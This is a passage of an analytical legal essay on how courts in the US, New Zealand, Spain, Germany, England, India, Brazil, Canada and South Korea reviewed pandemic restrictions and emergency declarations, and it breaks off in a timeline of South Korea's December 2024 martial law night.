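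The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention based its eviction ban on a 1944 statute that allows measures "necessary" to stop disease from spreading between states, and gives examples such as fumigation, disinfection and pest extermination. A trial judge found in May 2021 that the statute did not authorize the ban, but let it continue during the appeal. On June 29, in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), the Supreme Court refused by five to four to end it sooner. Justice Kavanaugh thought the ban unlawful, but voted to leave it in place because it would expire in a few weeks and the time would help the government distribute rent aid.

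The eviction ban lapsed on July 31, and three days later the CDC imposed a slightly narrower one. President Biden said that most constitutional scholars doubted the new ban would survive, but that the litigation would give the government time to pay out rental aid. The landlords returned to the Supreme Court on August 20, and the Court ended the ban by six votes to three on August 26, in the second *Alabama Association of Realtors* ruling (2021). The majority thought the examples in the statute showed that Congress had in mind measures that act directly on disease. It asked whether the agency's reading would also let the CDC order free grocery deliveries to the sick.

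Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, pointed to the words "other measures" in the same sentence of the statute and to the quarantine power, which restricts people more than a limit on evictions does. He also noted that the Delta variant had pushed new cases to about 150,000 a day, and that over 90 percent of counties now met the new order's criteria, up from fewer than 20 percent in June. The majority agreed that the public had a strong interest in fighting Delta, but said that agencies may not act unlawfully "even in pursuit of desirable ends". It added that Congress could pass a new ban, but Congress did not do so.

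The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, may issue emergency rules when workers face "grave danger" from a new hazard. On November 5, 2021, it required employers with at least 100 workers to ensure that they were either vaccinated or tested weekly and masked, a rule that covered 84 million people. The Supreme Court blocked the rule, six to three, in *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* on January 13, 2022. The majority held that COVID-19 is not an occupational hazard in most jobs because it spreads everywhere people gather. It also applied the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of vast economic or political significance.

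OSHA estimated that the rule would save more than 6,500 lives and prevent more than 250,000 hospitalizations in six months. The majority in *NFIB v. OSHA* did not dispute the estimate, and wrote that weighing lives against costs was a job for elected officials. The dissenters argued that Congress had already given that job to OSHA, whose factual findings bind the courts if substantial evidence supports them. They noted that OSHA also regulates fire and unsafe drinking water, which are dangerous outside work too. The government withdrew the rule within two weeks of the decision.

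On the same day, the justices upheld, five to four, a vaccine mandate for workers at health care institutions that receive federal medical funding (Somin 2022, *A Major Question of Power*). Roberts and Kavanaugh were in both majorities, and their votes decided the health-worker case. Since the disease and the vaccines were the same in both cases, the difference for those two justices lay in the statutes.

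### Why the results changed

Gorsuch attributed the Court's change of position in the worship cases to the passage of time. In November 2020 he wrote that Roberts's rationale for deferring in May had depended on how new the virus was and had "expired according to its own terms". He added that even if the Constitution had been set aside during the pandemic, this could not continue indefinitely.

The votes suggest a simpler cause, a change in the Court's membership. Eight justices sat in both cases, and none changed sides. Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch and Kavanaugh voted for the churches in May, when less was known about the virus, and again in November. Roberts, Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan voted against them both times. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who had voted with Roberts, died in September, and, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo* notes, the new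 majority included her successor, Amy Coney Barrett. That change alone turned a five-to-four loss for the churches into a five-to-four win.

New York's caps were also much stricter than California's, so the two cases did not pose quite the same question. Roberts might have voted against New York's caps if they had still applied to the claimants, and his vote in February 2021 suggests that he would have. The passage of time therefore seems a fair explanation for Roberts's votes, since he deferred early and then lost patience with rules that states had not refined. There is little sign that it affected the other justices' votes.

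Some of the new evidence supported the restrictions. By November, experts were more confident that long indoor gatherings spread the virus, and Breyer noted that the country was recording more new cases a day than ever before. But officials had also had the chance since May to write better rules, such as limits that varied with the size of the building.

Six justices voted against the government in both the eviction and vaccine cases, so it would have lost even if Ginsburg had still been on the Court and had voted for it. The change of judges therefore does not explain the rulings. The Court decided these cases on statutory authority partly because the defendants were now federal agencies, which have only the powers that Congress gives them. States have a general power to protect health, so challengers to state orders in federal court mostly had to rely on constitutional rights.

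Judges considered statutory authority from early in the pandemic. In May 2020, Wisconsin's supreme court struck down the state's stay-at-home order, four to three, because the health secretary had not followed the procedure for making rules. Some bars opened that evening. In October 2020, Michigan's supreme court ruled that the governor had lacked authority for her emergency orders since the end of April. Statutory rulings let judges stop a measure without disputing epidemiologists' advice. They also leave the legislature free to reinstate it, though this helps in an emergency only if the legislature can agree and act in time.

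### New Zealand, Spain, Germany and England

New Zealand's government told everyone to stay at home from March 26, 2020. Ministers and police spoke as if this were already the law, but the health order requiring it was not made until April 3. Andrew Borrowdale, a lawyer, challenged the legal authority for the lockdown, not the science behind it. On August 19, in *Borrowdale v Director-General of Health*, three High Court judges held that the government had limited people's rights without a legal basis for those nine days, although staying at home had been a necessary, reasonable and proportionate response. The court issued a declaration that the limits had been unlawful and rejected Borrowdale's other claims.

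The ruling did not free anyone, and Parliament had already passed a dedicated COVID-19 statute in May. But the ruling established that a prime minister cannot create legal duties at a press conference, even sensible ones. The order of April 3 satisfied that principle, and ministers could have done so earlier with little effort.

In Spain, the legality of the lockdown depended on which emergency regime the government had declared. The constitution provides for states of alarm, exception and siege. The government can declare a state of alarm by itself for fifteen days, but it needs the lower house's approval before declaring a state of exception. On March 14, 2020, it declared a state of alarm and ordered people to stay at home except for listed purposes. The right-wing party Vox challenged the decree. On July 14, 2021, the Constitutional Court ruled, six to five, that such a general confinement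 had suspended freedom of movement, not merely limited it, and that a state of alarm does not allow a suspension.

Spain's Constitutional Court held that the confinement required a state of exception, but the majority did not say that the confinement itself had been unnecessary. The dissenters had a good argument from the emergencies statute, which lists epidemics as a ground for a state of alarm and connects the state of exception with breakdowns of public order. The majority's reading would have required a prior vote by the lower house, which is a real safeguard, but that reading also pushes a government facing an epidemic toward a more severe regime. The ruling came sixteen months after the decree, and its main practical effect was on fines. Police had reported more than a million violations during the first state of alarm, and people could now ask to have their penalties annulled. The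 court ruled out compensation claims based on the judgment alone.

In October 2021 the same court found fault with the second state of alarm, which the lower house had extended for six months in one vote. The judges objected that the extension left parliament unable to review regularly whether the measures were still justified.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court examined the substance of the restrictions in the most depth. In April 2021 the German parliament passed the "federal emergency brake", which applied automatically in any district where new infections stayed above 100 per 100,000 people in a week. It limited private meetings and imposed a night curfew, and at higher rates schools had to stop teaching in person. Because these measures were set by statute, the court was reviewing legislation rather than executive action. In early May it refused to suspend the curfew while it considered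 the case, and in decisions dated November 19 it upheld the contact limits, the curfew and the school closures.

The judges applied the full proportionality test, using written answers from medical and scientific bodies. The curfew aimed to protect lives and hospitals. They found it suitable because private evening gatherings spread the virus and police could hardly check them inside homes. They saw no milder rule that parliament had to regard as equally effective. They found the burden acceptable because the law was temporary, applied district by district and had exceptions. At each factual step they asked whether parliament's assessment had a sound basis, and where the science was unsettled they accepted any tenable view. They also indicated that a legislature cannot rely on its first forecast indefinitely if it could have found better evidence in the meantime.

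One could object that a full test will rarely stop anything if it gives parliament wide latitude at every step. But parliament had to show its reasons, and the judgment recorded them for later courts. The brake had expired in June, so the decisions changed no rule in force. They came during a new wave of infections, and ministers, who were already discussing tighter measures, now knew what the constitution would allow.

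English judges decided the least. Simon Dolan, a businessman, challenged the regulations of March 26, 2020, which imposed the first lockdown. Ministers had repealed them by the time the Court of Appeal ruled on December 1, and the judges treated most of his claims as academic or unarguable. They did rule that the minister had the power to lock down a whole population under a 1984 public health act, because the question could arise again. They noted that scientific experts disagreed and said that weighing their views was "quintessentially" a political judgment. England was still in a second national lockdown on the day of the ruling, under newer regulations. A week earlier, the US Supreme Court majority had refused to treat the diocese's case as moot even though its zone had changed.

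| Case | From measure to ruling | Measure at the time of the ruling | What the ruling changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *South Bay* (United States) | 4 days | In force | Nothing; the cap continued |
| *Roman Catholic Diocese* (United States) | 7 weeks | Eased for the claimants | Barred the caps from returning |
| *Alabama Realtors* (United States) | Almost 12 months | In force | Ended the eviction ban |
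| *NFIB v. OSHA* (United States) | 10 weeks | Just taking effect | Stopped the vaccine-or-test rule |
| *Borrowdale* (New Zealand) | 5 months | Over | Declared nine days of lockdown unlawful |
| Emergency brake (Germany) | 7 months | Expired | Confirmed the powers for later waves |
| *Dolan* (England) | 8 months | Repealed | Confirmed the minister's power |
| First state of alarm (Spain) | 16 months | Over | Reopened fines |

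The American rulings were quick because they granted or refused interim relief, often after a few days of written argument. The foreign judgments were final, and the judges who gave them had more time and evidence. American claimants could win while a measure still mattered, but the justices decided disputes about disease transmission without hearing evidence themselves.

### Should review tighten as an emergency ages?

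The argument for early deference rests on uncertainty and speed. In the spring of 2020 officials did not know how the virus spread or how many people it would kill, and infections could multiply several times over before a court finished an ordinary hearing. Breyer added in the New York case that elected officials can gather expertise and adjust to changing facts faster than courts can. A court can defer on these grounds without believing that the officials were right.

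Emergency measures can outlast the reasons for them, and courts do not always review them more strictly as they age. Congress meant the first eviction ban to last 120 days, but some form of it lasted seventeen months, with a gap in the summer of 2020. In March 2020 the CDC also let border officials expel migrants without the usual asylum process, to keep the virus out. The agency tried to end that policy in 2022 because it no longer saw a health reason for it, and several states that wanted to limit migration sued to keep it. In December 2022 the Supreme Court voted five to four to leave the policy in place while it considered the states' request to join the litigation. Justice Gorsuch dissented, objecting that courts should not prolong a measure made for one emergency because officials had failed to deal with another.

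Holmes had said of emergency rent control that a law can lose its justification when the facts change, but that idea is hard to apply to the pandemic because the danger did not fade steadily. Delta was more contagious than the original virus, and on Breyer's account the eviction ban was better justified in August 2021 than in June. If judges became stricter with each passing month, they would be strictest when a worse variant arrived. Under a fairer rule, judges would follow the German court and ask what the government could have learned by then and whether it had revised the measure accordingly. New York's flat caps would fail that test seven months into the pandemic, and a sudden lockdown against an unfamiliar variant would probably pass.

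Governments can still defeat such a rule by replacing each measure before a court reaches it. Cuomo's shifting zones and the CDC's three-day gap had that effect, whatever their purpose. To prevent this, judges would have to measure a restriction's age from the first restriction of the same kind, as the US Supreme Court majority in effect did in November 2020, not from the latest version.

COVID-19 killed perhaps one in a hundred or fewer of the people it infected. With a far deadlier disease, most of the deaths that a lockdown could prevent might occur in the first weeks, when courts defer most to the executive. Review that became stricter later would then protect liberty only after the main decisions had been made. Whether the executive has legal authority does not depend in the same way on how long the emergency has lasted. Judges could have decided in the first week of the New Zealand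 lockdown whether an order existed and whether the statute behind it covered the restrictions.

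## Courts that ordered governments to do more: India and Brazil in the pandemic

People who challenged lockdowns complained that governments had done too much. In India and Brazil, hospitals, political parties and state governments complained that the national government was doing too little, and both supreme courts ordered it to act. These cases are harder for judges because a judge can end an unlawful curfew just by forbidding the police to enforce it, but getting oxygen to a hospital requires officials to find the oxygen, a tanker and a route, and the oxygen may have to come from another hospital.

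The claimant also needs a law that obliges the government to act, and some constitutions provide little help. In 1989 the US Supreme Court held that the due process guarantee limits what a state may do to people but does not generally require it to protect them from harm by others. India's constitution also forbids the state to take life without lawful procedure, but Indian judges have long read that clause as imposing a duty to protect life, including through emergency medical care. Brazil's 1988 constitution expressly makes health a right of everyone and a duty of the state.

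### Delhi's oxygen

Delhi had no bulk oxygen plant when India's second wave of COVID-19 reached it in April 2021. The central government divided the national supply among the states, and some of Delhi's share came from plants 1,200 to 1,500 kilometers away. On April 18 the Delhi government, run by a rival party, raised its forecast of the city's daily need from 300 metric tons to 700. Its allocation stayed at 490, and it received less than that.

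Several courts soon intervened in the same oxygen supply. On April 21, the Bombay High Court ordered the central government to restore oxygen that it had cut from the city of Nagpur (Hakim, 2021, *Centre's Order Reducing Oxygen Supply Hit Maharashtra As A Bolt From Blue*). The next day the Supreme Court of India, which in 1976 had refused to hear people detained without trial during a declared emergency, opened a case on its own initiative. It warned that High Court orders might speed supplies to some groups and slow them for others, and told the government to produce a national plan (Supreme Court of India, 2021).

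The judges gave their main order on April 30, in *In Re* (2021), a title that means "in the matter of" and is used when nobody has sued. They wrote that they wanted only a dialogue in which governments would justify their policies against the rights to life and equality, and did not mean to take over the executive's role. They went further on Delhi's oxygen. The central government had acknowledged the forecast of 700 tons in an affidavit, and its lawyer, Solicitor General Tushar Mehta, promised at the hearing to meet Delhi's demand. The judges made that promise a binding order, to take effect by midnight on May 3.

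Bar and Bench's *Water has gone above the head, now we mean business* reports that on May 1 the Delhi High Court ordered the government to deliver Delhi's allocation of 490 tons of oxygen that same day and threatened contempt proceedings, which let a court punish people who disobey it. Three days later, in *Rakesh Malhotra v. Government of National Capital Territory of India and Ors*, the High Court found that Delhi had not received even 490 tons on any day, although the government had by then raised the allocation to 590. Hospitals were closing beds because they lacked oxygen for them. A government lawyer argued that the Supreme Court had never ordered 700 tons. The High Court disagreed and summoned two senior officials to explain why it should not start contempt proceedings. One of them, Sumita Dawra, helped run the national oxygen supply, and four days earlier the Supreme Court had praised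 her and her team for continuing to work while infected with the virus.

The Supreme Court suspended the contempt notice on May 5, saying that bringing officials before the court would not solve Delhi's shortage, according to Bar and Bench (2021). It let the High Court keep monitoring supplies and told the government to file a delivery plan the next morning. Contempt can compel officials who are able to obey and choose not to, but the High Court's own adviser had reported, after talks with the suppliers, that they could deliver at most 520 tons a day with the existing infrastructure.

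The orders apparently increased oxygen deliveries to Delhi. On May 3, the city had received about 80 tons by 9 a.m. On May 4, it had received 307 tons by the same time, partly because extra oxygen had started arriving from Gujarat. This increase came before the High Court issued its contempt notice, so the Supreme Court's deadline probably mattered more than the threat of punishment. The government reported delivering 730.7 tons on May 5, but the total fell to 577 tons the next day.

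### One city's demand and a national supply

The plan the government filed on May 6 promised 700 tons on only two of the next nine days, and 560 on most of the others. Even those amounts depended on containers that companies were still leasing from abroad. The government said that Delhi did not need 700 tons, and warned that supplying that much might reduce other states' allotments and leave those states short of containers.

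In *Union of India v. Rakesh Malhotra and Another* (2021), two Supreme Court judges rejected the plan. "Daily basis means for every day," they wrote. They found that the government had produced no evidence for its claim that other states would lose oxygen. A week earlier, the government had told them that the country had no shortage of oxygen, only problems in moving it, and that steel plants held about 16,000 tons in their tanks. Delhi's lawyer said that the extra 210 tons were a small fraction of the 8,410 available nationally each day.

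The judges were entitled to expect evidence from the side that had the national figures. But the scarce resource was transport, and the judges answered mostly with figures about oxygen. The steel plants' tanks held 16,000 tons, about two days' national supply. India's tankers could carry 16,732 tons in all, and the states were allocated 8,606 tons a day. To deliver that, the average tanker would have had to complete a round trip in under two days. If tankers were that scarce, more oxygen for Delhi probably meant less for someone else. The judges heard from the central government, Delhi and two lawyers they had appointed to assist them, and the Supreme Court of India recorded no argument from any other state.

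The government also told the judges that Delhi's main hospitals and cylinder-filling stations could store 665 tons of oxygen, already held 353 and were using 372 a day. At that rate of use, deliveries of 700 tons a day would have filled every tank within about a day. The judges copied the figures into their order without discussing them. They had good reason not to treat 372 tons as Delhi's need, because hospitals that have closed beds for lack of oxygen use less of it. But they did not give that reason, and relied instead on the government's failure to dispute Delhi's calculation.

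In the same week, the High Court in Karnataka, a southern state, ordered the central government to supply 1,200 tons of oxygen a day for the state's patients, and the Supreme Court refused to block the order. Mehta objected that the system could not work if every High Court did this. Each order might be reasonable given the evidence about one state, but no High Court was responsible for the total across states.

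### The task force and the audit

On May 6 the Supreme Court also set up a national task force of ten doctors and two senior officials to design a scientific method for allocating oxygen. The government had agreed to the task force and kept the final decision on its recommendations. The 700-ton order remained in force until the task force reported. According to Udayavani's *NTF lauds "hard work and efforts" made by Centre on COVID-19 management* (2021), the doctors wrote in their first report that many of the steps they recommended were already under way.

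A separate group, led by Randeep Guleria, the director of a large public hospital in Delhi, audited the city's use of oxygen. Newspapers reported in June that the group had found Delhi's demand exaggerated fourfold. According to its interim report, as quoted in The Hindu, hospital tanks were full, tankers stood idle because they could not unload, and the surplus was "a disaster waiting to happen" for other states. The group estimated that the excess had probably affected twelve states with many cases, according to Business Today's *Kejriwal govt requested 4x more oxygen than it used*.

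The fourfold figure was based on faulty data. Scroll.in, an Indian news site, found that it came from comparing the 1,140 tons of oxygen that 183 hospitals initially reported using on May 12 with the 289 tons that the central government's formula gave for that day. Four hospitals had filled in the form wrongly, and the corrected total for the 183 was about 390 tons. After 214 hospitals had answered, the total was about 490 tons, which still excluded two of the city's largest COVID hospitals and everyone using oxygen at home. Guleria himself said that it would be inaccurate to conclude that Delhi had exaggerated, and that people should wait for the final report.

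Much of the rest of the dispute was about how many patients in ordinary hospital beds needed oxygen. The central formula assumed that half of the COVID patients in those beds did, while Delhi's assumed that all patients in ordinary beds with an oxygen supply did. For May 3, the peak of the wave in Delhi, the central formula gives 415 tons for hospitals and Delhi's gives 568. Delhi may have needed 700 tons that day, including oxygen for patients at home, but this is unproven. By the middle of the month, 700 tons was clearly too much. On May 13 the Delhi government said that it now needed 582 tons and offered the surplus to other states. The judges had set their figure near the peak of the wave and did not plan to hear the case again until May 17. Even so, Scroll.in reports that deliveries reached the allocated 590 tons on only three days between May 4 and May 14.

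### Brazil: protecting those willing to act

President Jair Bolsonaro opposed lockdowns and played down the disease, while many governors and mayors closed businesses. In March 2020 he issued a decree with the force of law that gave the federal government authority over certain decisions, including which services were essential. An opposition party sued. On April 15 the Supreme Federal Tribunal, Brazil's highest court, held that the decree did not remove the power of states and cities to take their own health measures.

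A week earlier, in a case brought by the national bar association, Justice Alexandre de Moraes had refused to tell the president which measures to adopt, because that choice belonged to the executive. But he held that the federal government could not override the distancing rules of states and cities. This approach avoids most of the difficulty of the Delhi orders, because the judge has to decide only who has the power to act, not how many beds or tankers a city needs. The approach helps only where another government is able and willing to act. Bolsonaro later claimed that the court had left him no role in the pandemic, and the court replied publicly that all levels of government shared the responsibility.

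The court used the same method in the vaccine cases. In October 2020 Bolsonaro overruled his health minister's plan to buy 46 million doses of CoronaVac, a Chinese vaccine that a São Paulo state institute was going to produce. Opposition parties asked the court to order the government to plan a national campaign. Justice Ricardo Lewandowski circulated a draft opinion that would have given the government 30 days to do so. The government filed a plan on December 11, before the full court had voted, and several researchers listed as contributors said they had never seen it. The plan had no starting date, so Lewandowski gave the minister 48 hours to supply one. The minister answered that vaccination would start within five days of the regulator's approval and the delivery of doses.

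On December 17 Lewandowski also ruled that if the federal government failed to carry out its plan or to supply enough doses in time, states and cities could vaccinate people themselves and, in some circumstances, import vaccines that certain foreign regulators had approved. Brazil's regulator authorized two vaccines on January 17, 2021, and the first person vaccinated that day, in São Paulo, received CoronaVac. The vaccine Brazil had on hand was the one a state had pursued against the president's wishes, though Lewandowski's ruling did not cause its approval.

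### Manaus and the Senate inquiry

Manaus, a city of about two million people in the Amazon, has few road links to the rest of Brazil. On January 14, 2021, its hospitals ran out of oxygen, and patients suffocated. The next day Lewandowski ordered the federal government to take every step available to it, above all by supplying oxygen. He also ordered it to file a detailed plan with dates and funding within 48 hours, and to update the plan every 48 hours while the emergency lasted. He did not specify how much oxygen to send or where to get it.

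The air force was already flying cylinders to the city, so it is hard to say whether the order brought any more oxygen. But in replying to it, the government's lawyers disclosed that the health ministry had learned on January 8, six days before the collapse, that oxygen might run short. Later that month Lewandowski approved the prosecutor general's request for a criminal investigation of the health minister.

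By then, or soon after, 32 of the 81 senators had signed a request for an inquiry into the federal government's handling of the pandemic. The constitution requires an inquiry when a third of the members ask for one, on a defined subject and for a fixed period. The Senate's president held the request back, arguing that the middle of a pandemic was the wrong time. On April 8 Justice Luís Roberto Barroso ordered him to open the inquiry, and the full court upheld the order ten to one. Bolsonaro accused Barroso of playing politics. The order had a firmer basis than most in this field because the constitution set out the conditions and the senators had met them. It also left supervision to politicians, who had the staff and mandate to question witnesses for months. In October the committee recommended criminal charges against Bolsonaro and dozens of others, but the prosecutor general did not charge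 him over the pandemic while he was in office.

### Ordering an amount, or ordering an answer

India's Supreme Court also issued orders that required only an explanation. From May 1, 2021, the central government left states and private hospitals to buy vaccines for people aged 18 to 44. On April 30 the judges asked how this would work with only two manufacturers and too few doses, but said that the policy choice was ultimately the executive's. On May 31 they described their role as "dialogic jurisdiction", meaning that they would draw out the government's reasons and test them against the constitution. They provisionally found the policy arbitrary. A week later Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced that the central government would take back the states' share of the buying and provide free doses for all adults. State governments had been pressing for the same change, so the court deserves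 only part of the credit.

In June 2020 Brazil's health ministry stopped publishing cumulative totals of cases and deaths. Supreme Court Justice Alexandre de Moraes ordered it to resume, and it did so within a day or so.

Orders to disclose information or produce a plan suit judges better than orders to allocate supplies. A judge can tell whether a ministry has published a figure or given a date, and a mistaken demand for an explanation takes up a few hours of officials' time, whereas a mistaken oxygen allocation can cause deaths in a state that is not in court. These orders also leave the government free to change course when the facts change. But a plan due in 48 hours is no use to a patient whose cylinder will be empty tonight, and a government can comply by submitting a plan with little substance, as Brazil did with its first vaccination plan. In the Delhi cases, the government had already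 promised the judges that it would meet the demand, and patients had died after that promise. This is the best defense of ordering a specific amount, though a lower amount that lapsed after a few days unless the judges renewed it would have done less harm if it was wrong.

Supervision is also hard to end. According to Udayavani's *SC seeks govt's report on recommendations of National Task Force on Oxygen* (2021), India's Supreme Court had received the task force's final report by August 9, but the audit of Delhi was still at its interim stage, and the court gave the government two more weeks to report what it had done. The court opened the case in April 2021 and last listed it for a hearing on May 19, 2026.

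## Was there an emergency at all? Canada in 2022 and South Korea in 2024

Judges in the pandemic cases mostly took the emergency for granted and asked whether the government could respond as it did. In the British detention case, Lord Hoffmann was alone in denying that the legal condition for an emergency existed. Courts in Canada and South Korea have since ruled against the declaration itself. Such a ruling has a wider effect than one against a single curfew or asset freeze, because all the special powers depend on the declaration. It also contradicts the executive's judgment of how dangerous the situation was.

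### How Canada's Parliament defined an emergency

Until 1988, Canadian judges had almost no power to review whether an emergency existed. Under the War Measures Act of 1914, a government proclamation was "conclusive evidence" of war, invasion or insurrection, "real or apprehended". Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau used the act in October 1970, after Quebec separatists kidnapped a British diplomat and a provincial minister. Police arrested nearly 500 people and released most of them without charge.

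The Emergencies Act replaced the War Measures Act. The original bill let the cabinet declare an emergency if it was "of the opinion" that one existed, but Parliament changed this to a belief "on reasonable grounds". The minister responsible, Perrin Beatty, said the change would let people challenge a declaration in court, according to the Federal Court of Appeal's decision in *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026).

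British judges had once made similar words almost meaningless. A wartime regulation let the Home Secretary detain anyone he had "reasonable cause to believe" had hostile associations. In *Liversidge v. Anderson* (1941), the House of Lords held, with Lord Atkin dissenting, that the minister only had to believe in good faith that he had such cause. *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), a post about the Canadian case on the legal blog Administrative Law Matters, says that common-law courts normally defer by reflex when they consider declarations of emergency.

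The Emergencies Act has separate parts for epidemics and natural disasters, international crises and war. To declare a "public order emergency", the category that covers unrest, the cabinet must reasonably believe that there is a national emergency. That means an urgent, critical and temporary situation that seriously endangers Canadians' lives, health or safety and exceeds a province's capacity or authority to deal with it. A serious threat to the government's ability to protect the country's sovereignty, security or territory also qualifies. Either kind of situation counts only if no other law of Canada can deal with it effectively.

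The emergency must also arise from "threats to the security of Canada". Parliament took the definition from the 1984 statute that created the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), the domestic intelligence agency. The definition covers espionage, sabotage, covert foreign interference and plots to overthrow the government. The part that mattered in 2022 covers activities directed toward or supporting "the threat or use of acts of serious violence against persons or property" for a political, religious or ideological purpose, but does not mention economic damage.

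### Nine days in February 2022

Hundreds of vehicles, many of them large trucks, reached Ottawa on January 28, 2022. The protesters opposed a new vaccination rule for truckers crossing the border and said they would stay until governments lifted every COVID-19 mandate. They blocked the streets around Parliament and honked their horns, and residents reported harassment and assaults. On February 2 the police chief said there might not be "a policing solution". Other protesters blocked border crossings, including the Ambassador Bridge in Windsor, Ontario, the busiest crossing into the United States.

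On February 14, 2022, Justin Trudeau's government declared a public order emergency throughout Canada. This was the first use of the 1988 Emergencies Act, according to CityNews' *Feds appealing use of Emergencies Act during 'Freedom Convoy' at Supreme Court* (2026). The next day the cabinet banned assemblies likely to breach the peace by seriously disrupting traffic or trade, interfering with critical infrastructure or supporting serious violence. It also banned traveling to these assemblies and giving money or goods to support them. Officials could require towing companies to remove trucks. Banks had to freeze, without a court order, the accounts of anyone who took part directly or indirectly, and report them to the police or the Canadian Security Intelligence Service.

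Police gave banks information on about 57 people and organizations, and the banks temporarily froze about 257 accounts. Between February 17 and 21, police in Ottawa arrested 196 people and removed 115 vehicles. The House of Commons approved the declaration on February 21, and the government revoked it two days later, before the Senate had voted.

Some blockades had ended without the special powers. Police cleared the Ambassador Bridge on February 13, two days after an Ontario judge granted an ordinary injunction. At Coutts, Alberta, police arrested eleven people on February 14 and seized 14 firearms, ammunition and body armor. Prosecutors charged four of the eleven with conspiracy to murder. The crossing reopened the next day.

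### The inquiry and the courts

The Emergencies Act requires an inquiry after every declaration. Justice Paul Rouleau, an Ontario appeals judge, heard evidence from the prime minister, eight other ministers and many officials, and reported on February 17, 2023. He concluded that the cabinet had met the legal threshold, but admitted that he did not find the factual basis overwhelming and that reasonable, informed people could disagree. He thought the cabinet could reach its own conclusion about the threat even though CSIS had reached a different one, and that words such as "threat" and "serious" left room for disagreement.

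In January 2024, Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court found the decision to invoke the act unreasonable. The two sides largely agreed on the facts but disagreed on their legal significance. Mosley wrote that he had at first leaned toward the government, and that he might have agreed to invoke the act "had I been at their tables". Legal arguments from the two civil liberties groups that had sued helped change his mind. On January 16, 2026, three judges of the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously upheld his ruling.

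The government's lawyers asked for great deference because the cabinet makes such decisions quickly and on policy grounds. The appeals judges agreed that the cabinet is due deference when it decides whether to use the act. They gave it much less deference on whether the legal conditions were met, because Parliament had defined those conditions precisely. They still applied reasonableness review, asking whether the cabinet had reasonable grounds to believe a threat existed.

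The definition of "serious violence" settled most of the case. The judges held that violence against people must involve at least bodily harm. The government argued that blocking vital infrastructure could be as dangerous as wrecking it, but the judges replied that this reading could cover any protest that blocked a pipeline or a railway. They also refused to give the definition different meanings for CSIS and the cabinet. They noted that nine other federal statutes borrow it, and reasoned that the cabinet should if anything face the stricter test, because the Emergencies Act grants much broader powers than CSIS has. Mosley had said that a definition written to restrain an intelligence agency might be a poor test for invoking emergency powers, but he thought only Parliament could change it.

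On violence against people, the judges examined what ministers knew at the time. CSIS had assessed that the protests were not a threat to the security of Canada under the definition, although its director supported using the act. The country's most senior civil servant sent Trudeau a memo recommending the declaration and promising a separate, more detailed threat assessment, but nobody wrote one. The memo also warned that its conclusion on the security threat "may be vulnerable to challenge". The head of the federal police had said in an email that officers had not yet exhausted the available tools, but she did not get to tell ministers this at their February 13 meeting.

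The judges called Coutts the only clear instance of threatened serious violence, and police had handled it under the ordinary criminal law. In 2024 a jury acquitted two of the four men charged with conspiracy to murder, and the other two pleaded guilty to lesser offenses. A court reviewing the declaration could not consider those outcomes, because ministers did not know them when they declared the emergency on February 14, 2022.

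The courts' reasoning is strong on economic harm, because the damage from the border blockades was real but was not violence in any usual sense of the word. It is weaker on violence against people. The judges wanted evidence that the legal threshold had been met, and accepted caution as a legitimate part of the cabinet's discretion. But a "threat" of violence is partly a forecast, so caution is also relevant to whether the threshold was met. A government that finds one armed group among protesters has some reason to fear another. Rouleau gave that fear more weight than the judges did. They were more concerned about the missing assessment, which the cabinet could have asked for earlier.

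The Federal Court of Appeal also noted that Rouleau had a different job, which was to inquire into the circumstances of the declaration. He accepted that his opinion on the threshold did not bind any court.

Mosley had also found that there was no national emergency, since most provinces were coping and most premiers had told Trudeau they did not need the act. Only Ontario could not cope, because of the protest in Ottawa. If an emergency affects just one province, the cabinet may declare it only after that province says it cannot cope. A declaration limited to Ottawa would therefore have been easier to defend on this point, but the government would still have needed grounds to believe there was a threat of serious violence.

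The appeals judges agreed that there was no national emergency. They also found that the assembly ban violated freedom of expression by criminalizing even peaceful protesters, and that the financial order allowed unreasonable searches. The Federal Court of Appeal's *2026 FCA 6* (2026), a short public summary, describes the powers as amounting to "a temporary amendment of the Constitution".

### Why judges decided a case about powers that had ended

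The government asked Mosley to dismiss the challenges as moot, and the challengers admitted that no live dispute remained. Canadian judges may still hear a moot case if both sides will argue it fully and a ruling is worth the court's time. Mosley thought that refusing to hear the case would let a government use the act again without knowing its limits. He also reasoned that Parliament must have expected courts to check for "reasonable grounds" when it required them. If mootness had ended the case, no declaration as short as this one could come before a judge.

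The rules on standing helped too. Edward Cornell and Vincent Gircys could sue because banks had frozen their accounts. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) and the Canadian Constitution Foundation had no frozen accounts, but Canadian courts sometimes let organizations sue in the public interest. The CCLA agreed that police had to dismantle the blockades and was not defending the convoy.

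The government asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear the case, saying it needed to keep the tools to protect Canadians. The Court agreed on October 22, 2026, and also let the two organizations bring cross-appeals, according to its docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026). The last filing deadline is May 10, 2027, and there is no hearing date yet. Until the justices rule, the appeals court's decision remains the most authoritative reading of the act.

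The Court will also consider a dispute about evidence. The act formally gives the power to declare an emergency to the governor general, who signs what the cabinet decides. The government argued that only the papers before the governor general counted, which would have kept most of what advisers told ministers out of court. The lower courts called this a fiction, because the cabinet makes the decision and, in this case, had left it to the prime minister. If the government wins this point, judges in a future emergency could have little to check a declaration against except the reasons the government chose to publish.

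### Six hours in Seoul

South Korea's constitution lets the president declare martial law in war, armed conflict or a "similar national emergency", when he needs the military to maintain public order. He must consult the cabinet first and notify the National Assembly without delay. If a majority of all Assembly members demand an end to martial law, he must lift it.

President Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative, faced an Assembly that the opposition controlled. On the night of December 3, 2024, he said on television that "anti-state forces" in the opposition sympathized with North Korea. According to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026), he had called 11 cabinet members to his office shortly before the broadcast, and several later testified that he simply told them what he had decided. The times below are approximate.

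| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| December 3, 10:17 p.m. | Yoon meets ministers for about five minutes |
| 10:27 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law on television |
| 11:00 p.m. | A military decree takes effect that bans all political activity, including the Assembly's, and puts the media under military control |
| 11:48 p.m. | Helicopters carrying special forces land at the Assembly |
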